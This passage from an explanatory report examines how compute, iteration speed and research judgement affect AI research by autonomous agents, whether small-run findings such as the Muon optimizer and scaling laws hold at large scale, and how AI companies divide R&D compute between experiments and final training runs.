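The agent worked this out from its results without any hint from SkyPilot. It then began screening ideas on the H100s and retesting the best two or three on the H200s. The retests were useful because one setting that sometimes won on the H100s consistently lost on the H200s. A proxy run only slightly shorter than the real test therefore sometimes ranked two options wrongly, though the options were probably close in performance. The experiment doesn't show whether findings from five-minute runs hold for much larger models.

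### More agents with the same compute

A laboratory can also put several agents on the problem without adding compute. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) gave the five-minute task to nine agents. Three proposed experiments and six ran them. All nine could read one another's results, and they criticised proposals before using compute on them. The team reached a loss of about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while a single agent using autoresearch needed 65.

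The gap was wider when both started from a program that the team had already improved. The team accepted six more improvements in 93 experiments, not counting a seventh that only remeasured the starting point. The single agent found none in 100. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values and never proposed the first change that helped the team.

Gao and colleagues then removed parts of the system while keeping the compute the same. When each agent worked alone, seeing only its own results, the best loss was 0.9833, compared with 0.9777 for the full team. This comparison is close to a direct test of premise 3 of the argument for fast iteration, that each result improves the next idea, and it supports the premise. The size of the effect varied by task. On a task about communication between cells, isolated agents scored less than half as well as the team, but on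 one drug-discovery task they did almost as well.

This team's time per experiment fell by a factor of only 1.52 with two GPUs and 2.18 with four. The agents still had to read, discuss and decide, and extra GPUs don't speed that up.

The rule for accepting changes matters too. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent ran about a hundred experiments, one at a time, over ten weeks on a shared cluster to design an unusual image-recognition network. It reverted every change that didn't immediately raise the score. One early idea produced roughly 80% of the improvement on a standard set of small images, and dozens of later ideas added almost nothing.

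Safdar and Saadeldin blame the rule for most of the agent's caution, because a bold redesign often makes a network worse before further changes make it better. The agent started improving again after they gave it access to published research and let it change more of the code. They made several changes at once, so the cause is uncertain, but the agent still used the same model and ran one experiment at a time. The earlier plateau probably came from a lack of new kinds of ideas, although it looked like a lack of trials.

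### Better experiments on the same machine

TasteVal, the test of research taste that Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, fixes the compute at 40 hours on a single H100 and varies who chooses the experiments. Its eight tasks include selecting training text, training language models and predicting people's preferences. The participants, human or AI, only describe experiments and interpret the results. The same coding agent writes and runs the programs for everyone, so programming skill matters little.

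Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading companies and universities, and at least two attempted each task. They compared models with the best human attempt at each task. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed greatly between tasks.

The results of weaker models show how much the choice of experiments matters. The experts matched the final score of OpenAI's older model o1 with about 7% of the compute it used, or less than three hours. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03 on the same scale, so Opus 5.5 made roughly 80 times better use of the machine. The older models often found one solution and then only adjusted its settings.

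Extra training runs brought no measurable benefit in one comparison. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own code instead of sending instructions to the coding agent, it completed about three times as many runs on the same compute budget. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the usual arrangement. It checked its work against the official score only half as often, so many of the additional runs may have given it little useful information.

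The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied across repeats of the same run, and they later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run with a different random starting point. A researcher who doesn't repeat runs can spend later rounds building on an improvement that was only noise.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether a model could use the wait for a result productively, as people did in Morfield and colleagues' simplest task. They made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) or the current run had finished. The model began writing down numerical predictions and listing the results that would make it stop a run. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the confidence interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

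Accurate predictions would save compute, because researchers don't need to run experiments whose results they already know. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and earlier results. Recent models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. So the results of AI research experiments are somewhat predictable, at least on these tasks, but still far from fully predictable.

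### Busy machines and useful work

Fast machines and quick access help only if the experiments are relevant to the question. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much of the GPU time that agents used was necessary for the answer. In each of nine tasks, agents were given a question and a list of possible experiments, usually with four GPUs to run them on. The GPUs were simulated by replaying the timing and results of real recorded runs, so the correct answer was known in advance and only the time to reach it varied.

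One task was to decide which of nine optimizers to adopt. An optimizer is the rule by which a network adjusts its numbers during training. The new optimizer had to reach a lower loss than the current one without taking more than 25% longer. The files offered 50 training runs, five each for the nine candidates and the current optimizer, but eight of the candidates could be ruled out within their first half hour because they were too slow or otherwise couldn't pass.

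A careful schedule stops those eight runs early and reaches the answer in 4.0 hours. Opus 5.5 ran all 50 to the end and got the right answer after 19.0 hours. Its GPUs were busy 93% of the time, which is very good by the usual measure of utilisation.

Across all nine tasks, the agents spent 52% of the GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary work. The GPUs were idle for the remaining 26%. Much of the idle time came from starting one very long job late, which left the other GPUs unused until it finished. These percentages overstate normal waste, because Pakhomov and colleagues designed 28 tasks and kept nine on which agents persistently wasted time.

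They tried several simple remedies with two of the models:

| | No help | Reminder to keep GPUs busy | Automatic job scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU idle while a job could have started | 5.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| GPU idle with nothing to start | 22.4% | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| GPU doing unneeded work | 21.3% | 26.3% | 24.6% |

The reminder almost eliminated the kind of idleness it targeted, but the agents filled some of the time with runs that couldn't change the answer. Asking them to finish as fast as possible didn't solve the problem either.

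A more effective remedy was to have the agent write a plan first. For each candidate, the plan listed the quickest check that could rule it out, and a program ran those checks before anything else. In one task, the model Sonnet 5.5 had to decide which ways of compressing a language model's working memory kept its scores nearly intact. Without help, it ran all 40 evaluations and took 9.7 hours. With the plan, it rejected six candidates within half an hour and finished in 4.5 hours. Across five models, planning removed 82% of the extra time the agent took compared with a careful schedule. Planning helped less when the agent didn't decide in advance when to stop collecting data or badly underestimated how long a job would take.

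A laboratory with enough GPUs can skip this kind of planning, but it will use more compute. None of the 50 optimizer runs lasts longer than 142 minutes, so a laboratory with 50 idle GPUs could start them all at once and have the answer in under two and a half hours, sooner than the careful schedule on four GPUs. It would use 70.6 GPU-hours for work that needs only 15.4. If many machines would otherwise sit idle, that may be better than spending a researcher's time on planning the order. When compute is scarce, the extra GPU-hours delay other people's experiments.

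Agents can also keep real machines in use for days. In *Athanor* (October 2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues gave four agents eight GPUs each for 104 hours. The agents had to turn a raw language model, which only predicts text, into a useful assistant. The resulting assistant scored 67.3 on a set of six tests, slightly above the 66.5 scored by the assistant that the raw model's developer had released.

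Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, as they did in the optimizer task, but according to the chips' own readings, they were computing for only about 75% of the hours. The difference came partly from jobs starting up and from training steps in which most chips waited for the longest answer to finish. The agents spent 87% of their time waiting for jobs, while GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time. Agents like these would benefit from quicker results, because a typical reinforcement-learning run took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation another 26 minutes.

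But the four agents explored very little. Within an hour, all of them had chosen the same public collection of training examples, and they soon dropped the alternatives they tried later. The score reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000. Working in parallel still helped, because models that combined several agents' training did better than any single agent's model. Zhou and colleagues point out that four copies of one agent start with the same expectations. Adding copies therefore gives a laboratory more trials but not necessarily more kinds of ideas.

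### Speed, abundance and judgement

None of these studies gave the same agents the same number of GPUs and varied only the wait. SkyPilot changed the number of machines, TasteVal changed who chose the experiments, and the other agent studies changed the size of the team or the way it planned. So the claim that short queues make AI research faster still depends on theory and on experiments with people. Those experiments support it only moderately, because the clearest gain comes from a dozen programmers and the 415 cadets were no faster.

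The evidence about adding machines is better. Extra machines save time when agents can run many useful tests at once, but sixteen machines made the work at most nine times as fast, and perhaps only three times. Differences in judgement often had a larger effect. Careful planning made the optimizer task almost five times as fast on the same four GPUs, and the best and worst models on TasteVal differed by a factor of about 80. These numbers come from different tasks, so they can't be used to calculate how many machines would make up for poor judgement. They do suggest that giving more compute to researchers with poor judgement is an expensive way to make progress.

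All of the agent tasks had quick, clear scores, which makes trial and error unusually effective. Autoresearch reduces each result to one number after five minutes, and TasteVal usually scores a solution in less than ten minutes. Doing well didn't require deciding which problem was worth solving or coming up with a new kind of idea. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final solutions and found no component that was new to the published literature. The experts' solutions contained none either.

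Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions of four tasks in which the models couldn't see how they were scored. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. In response, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 usually made them from its own training data, and its results on them often predicted the real score poorly.

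## Tests of whether small-run findings hold at large scale

The agents in these experiments improved models that train in minutes, while AI companies want to improve models that train for months. Small runs need a correlation of only about 0.475 with full-size runs to break even, but real small runs may not correlate that well. Researchers have studied this by training the same methods at several sizes and by following ideas from small models into very large ones.

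### Forecasting a large run from small ones

As compute increases, a language model's loss (here per token instead of per byte) falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss and C is the compute of the training run in operations (FLOP). E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers choose A and α to fit their results, and α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls.

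In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT fitted this curve to small modern language models. With E set to 1.9, they got A = 86.2 and α = 0.093, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 19%.

To forecast a large run, a researcher trains several small models of increasing size, fits a curve to their losses, and extends it. The MIT team's curve gives losses of 4.70, 4.16 and 3.73 for runs of 10^16, 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP. It gives 2.68 for a run of 10^22 FLOP, which uses ten thousand times as much compute as the largest of the three.

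Ladders are also useful for comparing two methods. Suppose a new method has an α of 0.093 and the old one 0.067, but at 10^16 FLOP the new method's reducible loss is 10% higher. Researchers who tested only at that size would reject the new method. But its disadvantage shrinks as compute grows and disappears at about 40 times the original compute, and in larger runs the new method is better. Three runs of each method, spanning a hundredfold range of compute, would show this.

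Testing whether small-run findings hold at larger scale can take little extra compute. Dean advised testing ideas at a thousandth of full scale. If a laboratory also runs each idea at a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of full scale, it uses only 11% more compute.

### Carrying settings over to a larger model

A good method can fail in a large model because its settings are wrong. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network's weights. The best learning rate for a small model is often bad for a large one, and searching for the best value at full size takes too much compute. Hyperparameter transfer uses rules to convert settings found on a small model into settings for a large one. The best-known rules are muP (maximal update parameterization).

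Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, derive such rules for several optimizers. The rule for Adam, a close relative of the standard optimizer AdamW, follows in four steps:

1. Each unit in a layer adds up the signals from n units in the layer before it, where n is the width of the network.
2. At every training step, Adam changes each connection by roughly the learning rate, η, however wide the network is.
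3. These changes mostly push the sum in the same direction, so the unit's output changes by about η × n.
4. To keep that change the same size in a wider network, η has to be proportional to 1/n.

If a learning rate of 0.008 works best at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.0005 at a width of 4,096, which is 16 times as large. With the old learning rate, each step would change the outputs 16 times as much as intended, and training could easily become unstable.

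Other optimizers need different rules. For Muon, a newer one, the learning rate for a square layer should stay the same at every width. Applying Adam's rule to Muon in this example would make the learning rate 16 times too low. According to Qiu and colleagues, at least one large study of Muon used Adam's rule.

A slightly wrong learning rate can hide the whole benefit of a good new method, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. Researchers may therefore conclude that a method doesn't work at scale when they have only set it up badly.

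The rules aren't exact. Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate still drifted for some optimizers at practical widths, although limiting the size of each update mostly corrected this. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that muP transferred the learning rate and one other setting cleanly to models with up to 3.7 billion parameters.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

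Muon is probably the most successful idea to come out of very small runs in recent years. It comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public race to train a small language model as fast as possible, which Jordan (2024) set up in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a model with about 124 million parameters until its loss on a standard collection of web text reaches 3.28. They can change almost anything except the text. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

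| Date | Record | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's program, the starting point |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | better learning rate and encoding of word positions |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | a new software tool for attention, after several other changes |
| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | many more small changes |
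| June 2026 | 1.29 minutes | changes found by an automated research system |

The last record comes from the AI company Recursive, whose system cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026). Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* says the company chose this task and Karpathy's autoresearch partly because they give quick feedback. A full attempt at the record now takes about ten GPU-minutes.

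AdamW sets the size of each change separately for every weight in the network, while Muon adjusts a layer's whole weight matrix at once. The raw change to a matrix is much stronger in some directions than in others, and Muon makes the strengths nearly equal. If the averaged change has the singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ, Muon replaces it with an approximation of UVᵀ, computed in five rounds of matrix multiplication because an exact calculation would be too slow. Jordan and his collaborators worked out many of these details by experiment on an even smaller task, training networks to recognise the pictures in CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible.

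Muon cut the speedrun record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26. Jordan estimated that, after some refinement, Muon needed about a third less training text than Adam for the same result and added less than 2% to the running time.

Jordan also tested whether the speedrun's methods worked in a larger model. In October 2024 he scaled the record program at the time up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model of that size, for $233. Karpathy's program had cost $576, or 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same version of Jordan's program was 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as Karpathy's. The two comparisons use different measures of success, but they suggest that most, but not all, of the gain remained after a twelvefold increase in size.

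Karpathy later adopted many of the speedrun's improvements in nanochat, his program for training small chatbots. Willison (2026) quotes him saying he could now beat GPT-2 on a standard set of tests for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019, though cheaper hardware accounts for some of the drop.

Companies then used Muon to train much larger models. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, lists the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V4. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. This is strong evidence that a method developed on tiny models can be useful at the largest scale, but it doesn't show how much compute Muon saves there. Measuring that would require training a trillion-parameter model twice, which nobody is likely to do just to compare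 optimizers.

The speedrun is weaker evidence that new ideas come from small runs. METR classified all 77 records set by March 2026 according to where the idea originated. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted from elsewhere by a factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented by a factor of 1.6. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but inventions made up a third of the records after January 2025. Researchers with more compute had developed many of the imported ideas, so the speedrun mostly shows how quickly people can select and combine known methods on a small machine.

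METR also points out that the history contains only ideas that worked. Nobody knows how many attempts failed for each record, or how many rejected ideas would have helped a larger model.

### Optimizers in larger models

Researchers disagree about how large Muon's advantage is in bigger models. A team at Moonshot found that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW in models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The paper *Muon* (2025) found a similar efficiency gain, which grew slightly with model size.

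*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rival optimizers at four model sizes, after carefully tuning the settings of each. The best rivals, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion.

| Study | Parameters | Muon's efficiency compared with AdamW |
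|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's team | 0.4 to 1.5 billion | about 2 times at every size |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.1 to 1.2 billion | falls from at most 1.4 times to 1.1 times |
| Qiu and colleagues, correct scaling rules | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 times at every size |
| Qiu and colleagues, learning rate not rescaled | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | disappears quickly as models grow |

Wen and colleagues traced many of the larger claims to badly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe made AdamW train a 100-million-parameter model twice as fast. A new optimizer that seems twice as fast as AdamW in that recipe may therefore be no faster than a well-tuned AdamW. These small runs were misleading because researchers had tuned the new optimizers more carefully than AdamW, not because the runs were small.

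The speedrun partly avoids this problem because anyone who finds better settings for an old method can claim the next record. Jordan said of papers about new optimizers, "I only trust speedruns," according to varunneal, who describes later improvements to Muon.

Wrong settings could also explain some of the decline that Wen and colleagues found in larger models. They tuned each optimizer directly for models with up to about 0.5 billion parameters but extrapolated the settings for 1.2 billion. Much of the decline came at 1.2 billion, since the best optimizers were still about 1.3 times as efficient as AdamW in the smaller models. Qiu and colleagues suspect that poor settings for larger models are the main reason the studies disagree, and their own results support this. But the question isn't settled, because their models were hardly larger and Wen and colleagues also trained on much more text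 per parameter.

If the advantage kept falling at the rate Wen and colleagues measured, it would disappear at around three billion parameters. That would make it odd that several companies chose Muon for models hundreds of times larger, though they may have had other reasons, such as its lower memory use.

A third comparison, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is mostly because of batch size. Semenov and colleagues tuned most thoroughly with batches of 0.1 million tokens or fewer, which suit one to eight GPUs. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 0.4 million, because their hardware, equivalent to about 12 H100s, couldn't run efficiently with smaller ones. If they are right, the size of a team's machine can influence which method the team finds best, even when the models are the same size.

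The better optimizer can also depend on whether efficiency is measured by data or by time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on small language and image models. Muon won every comparison when both trained on the same amount of data, but AdamW was ahead on language when both had the same amount of time. The standard version of Muon spent over half of the training time on its own calculations, far more than the 2% Jordan measured in the speedrun, so the result probably depends heavily on the software and the batch size.

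Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times towards the end of training. Successive halving, which stops trailing runs early, can therefore eliminate the better optimizer. Muon was best when models trained on relatively little text for their size, but two other optimizers did better when the models trained on eight times as much.

In all these size comparisons, small runs were more reliable for identifying good optimizers than for measuring how good they were. Even in the most sceptical study, Muon was still ahead of AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. Small runs are therefore good enough for deciding which ideas to test at larger scale, but not for deciding whether a saving justifies the risk of using a new method in a final training run.

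### Parameter Golf

OpenAI ran a similar contest, Parameter Golf, in the spring of 2026. Contestants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a language model, and the finished model and its code had to fit into 16 megabytes. More than 1,000 people took part, most using coding agents, and a sponsor provided $1 million of compute. The best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 bits per byte in about six weeks.

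OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* praises nine of the record submissions but names no idea that the company has reused in a larger model. It describes the contest as a way to involve people in research and find talent. Contestants did use ideas from larger models, and many used versions of Muon.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed 1,430 submissions and 84 techniques. They first compared the average score of submissions that used a technique with the average of those that didn't. By this measure, GPTQ, a method of compressing the finished model, improved the score by 0.155, almost as much as the score improved over the whole contest. When they repeated the comparison among the 429 best submissions, GPTQ's effect became slightly negative. Most other techniques also lost nearly all of their apparent benefit, because strong submissions used them together with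 many other improvements.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar acknowledge that neither comparison is a controlled experiment, but they suggest that a technique's value can depend on the rest of the recipe even when model size stays the same. They also cite a 2021 study by Narang and colleagues, who tested dozens of published changes to the standard language-model design and found that almost none reliably improved it. A small test on a weak baseline can therefore mislead a laboratory, just as a test on too small a model can.

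One technique clearly helped the best submissions too, improving the score by 0.080. It mixed the network's predictions with those of a simple table of how often short sequences of text occur. A larger network might gain less from such a table, because a tiny one may have little room to memorise common phrases. However, Paudel and Sheshappanavar mention earlier work in which very large tables still helped large models.

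Other gains depended on the rules of the contest. Storing each number in six bits instead of eight freed about four megabytes, which contestants used for extra layers. That helps when a model has to fit into 16 megabytes, but it's no reason to expect the same benefit elsewhere. About a fifth of the total improvement came from giving the model more context during scoring, without changing the model.

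### Gains that grow with scale

The strongest evidence against relying on small runs comes from Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT team looked for the sources of this gain with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs.

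The components the team tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in small models, and most contributed less than a factor of two. Multiplying their separate gains gives an expected improvement of 21.7 times over the older design, but the measured improvement was 7.9 times. Even with generous estimates from other papers for better data and for changes the team hadn't tested, the total gain stayed below 100 times.

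The team then trained ladders of two kinds of network. The older kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads text one token at a time. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most current language models use, can look at many tokens at once. The Transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the stricter target of 2.5.

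The difference comes from the scaling exponent α, which was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage almost doubles every time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold. The team extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget of a notable 2023 model, and reconstructed a total gain of 3,360 times.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
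|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes that help about equally at every size | 2.6 times | 12% |

The two changes whose value depends on scale make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. A laboratory that only trained models at 10^16 FLOP would have seen perhaps a 20-fold improvement over the same period, which is less than the improvement in hardware.

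Most of the benefit of better algorithms went to people who could train large models, which partly supports the argument for large runs. But researchers didn't necessarily need large runs to find those algorithms. The Transformer was already ahead in the smallest comparison, so researchers would have chosen it from a small test but underestimated how much it would help later.

The team also found the difference in α without a large machine. Its Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, at most a quarter the size of the speedrun model. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older kind of GPU, or at most 576 GPU-hours. So researchers can use small runs to find that a method improves with scale, as long as they train models at a series of increasing sizes and compare the slopes.

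The large-scale figures are much less certain than the slopes. The team's biggest runs used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate the curves by a further factor of about 60,000. When the team made the gap between the two values of α 25% larger or smaller and kept the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimated total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. An LSTM with better settings might also have scaled better, because researchers have spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling Transformers.

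The task looks easier than it was because the team knew in advance which comparison would be interesting. A researcher in 2017 would have had to notice the slope among many other ideas, most of which barely affected it. Small differences in slope are also hard to judge. The team's modern Transformer had an α of 0.093 and an older version had 0.089. The team reasonably treats these as nearly the same, but over a millionfold increase in compute the difference would add up to a factor of about 1.8.

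### The Kaplan rule and its correction

The second of the two scale-dependent changes corrected a mistake that came partly from small runs. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used scaling laws to work out how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a different answer, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they used it to train.

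Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Under Kaplan's rule, a tenfold increase in compute goes to a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Under Chinchilla scaling, both grow by a factor of about three.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss as

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

The first term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the second shrinks as it is trained on more text. Models sized by Kaplan's rule were trained on so little text for their size that the second term stayed high. Gundlach and colleagues turned this into a formula for how much more compute a run needs under Kaplan's rule than under Chinchilla scaling.

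| Training compute under Kaplan's rule | Multiple of the compute that Chinchilla scaling needs |
|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 1.07 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.01 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3 |

The two rules are almost equally good around 10^19 FLOP, so more runs of that size would have seemed to confirm Kaplan's rule. But a laboratory following it at 10^23 FLOP would have wasted most of its compute. It is uncertain how much compute was actually wasted, because nobody knows how many developers followed the rule.

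Later studies traced the error to the small size of the models and to two choices that distort small runs more than large ones. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token. That table is a small share of a large model's parameters but can be nearly all of a tiny one's. In the smallest Transformer in the MIT experiments, the table has 32 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, or 1.6 million parameters, which is about the size of the whole model. Kaplan and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over a warm-up period of fixed length, which takes up a larger share of a short run.

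So a prediction from small runs can be wrong even when the curve fits them well, if something that hardly matters in large models affects the smallest runs. More runs of the same sizes wouldn't have helped Kaplan and colleagues, who needed either larger runs or a better understanding of what was peculiar about the small ones.

### Which ideas carry over

Ideas from small runs transfer to large ones most reliably when they fix a problem that models of every size have. Layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady strength, sped up training in the small networks of 2016 and is still common in large ones. Josephson and his colleagues combined it with two other widely used improvements in a 165-million-parameter model and got the same result with about 3.5 times less compute than without them.

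Most improvements found in the speedrun seem to belong to this group. The post *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, by a member of the MIT team, compares the gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and finds them similar, though slightly larger in the small model. None of the speedrun's methods clearly becomes more valuable as models grow. In the medium version of the race, which uses a 350-million-parameter model, most of the progress came from transferring the small version's improvements, largely in a single step.

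Finely tuned learning-rate schedules, limits that keep a network's outputs within a narrow range, and other tricks that suit one model size are less likely to transfer. Jordan himself doubts that such limits will work in much larger models. A laboratory usually discovers these failures quickly when it tests the tricks at the next size up, so it wastes some compute but doesn't miss anything.

Small runs can miss ideas that solve a problem only large models have. Multi-query attention, which Google introduced in 2019, reduces the memory a language model needs to generate text. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, for which memory wasn't a serious limit, and it didn't make training more efficient. It became important when models grew. A scaling ladder that measured only loss would probably have missed its value too, but researchers could have calculated the memory saving on paper.

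The choice of training text is harder to classify. The same post describes data as a typical scale-dependent improvement, with savings that are large early in training, then level off, and later grow again. Two collections of text may therefore rank differently after a short run than after a long one. The ranking can also depend on the test, since a collection may look better only because it resembles the test questions.

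The hardest ideas to test with small runs are those that don't work at all below a certain model size, which may be true of training on human ratings. If every small model fails completely, there is no trend across sizes to measure. Josephson thinks medium-sized runs are the practical answer. When others objected that progress hadn't slowed even as runs near the largest size became rarer, he replied that what leading laboratories call a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many effects of scale. Two hundred H100s do 9,600 GPU-hours of work in two days. One of the first laboratory's eight-chip machines would need 50 days for the same run.

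## How AI companies and research clusters use their machines

A leading AI company can run thousands of small experiments, a few enormous ones or a mixture, so how it divides its chips is evidence of what it thinks works, although customers and competitors also influence the choice. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research and development (R&D) compute spending that went to final training runs at OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

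| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

At each company, more than three quarters of the money paid for something other than training the released models.

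### How the estimate works

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. To find the cost of each final run, Denain and Wu started from the number of operations (FLOP) it took:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × efficiency × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The chip assumed for most models has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Efficiency is the fraction of that speed that a run achieves. At 25% efficiency, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The same run costs $5.6 million at 15% efficiency and $3 an hour, and $1.2 million at 35% efficiency and $1.50 an hour.

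Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn efficiencies and prices. Where a company had published too little about a model, they also drew the number of operations at random. Each repetition used the same efficiency and price for all models, since these depend largely on the market and the period. A wrong guess therefore shifts all the cost estimates in the same direction, so the errors don't average out. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because companies pay for compute months before a model appears.

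The share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs is least certain for MiniMax, mostly because of its video model Hailuo 02. That model's final run probably cost between $5 million and $51 million (a 90% interval), and the upper figure would be 36% of the company's R&D compute spending. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with an interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for the rest of the company, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments in total spending. Z.ai's share may be slightly too high, because its disclosed spending covers rented computing but not the machines it owns.

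Denain and Wu are also inconsistent about the efficiency of reinforcement learning, which they give as 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. A run at 1% efficiency costs five times as much as one at 5%.

The OpenAI figures come from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The reports gave $3 billion for "training compute" in 2024, and $1 billion as that year's share of "research compute", a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading it over two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion in total. If the period were four years, the total would be $7 billion, and the share for final training runs would fall to about 7%.

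Most of OpenAI's final-run spending went to one model, GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated that it trained for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The midpoints of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, give 185 million GPU-hours and a cost of about $390 million. If the training time, number of GPUs and hourly price were all at the top of their ranges, the cost would be $1.2 billion, still only 24% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The exact share is uncertain, but it is hard to find plausible assumptions under which final runs took most of that spending.

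### What the rest of the money bought

The other 90% includes much more than small experiments. Companies test ideas at many sizes, generate synthetic data (training text that a model writes) and train models they never release. They also do large rehearsals, often called derisking runs, before committing to a final run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that companies can use significant compute for reward models, which grade another model's answers during training, and for distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

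Whether a run counts as final also depends on what the company does with the model. OpenAI probably began GPT-4.5 as an attempt at GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If OpenAI had shelved GPT-4.5, its $390 million would have counted as exploration, and the share for final runs would have dropped from 9.6% to about 2%, even though the computation was the same.

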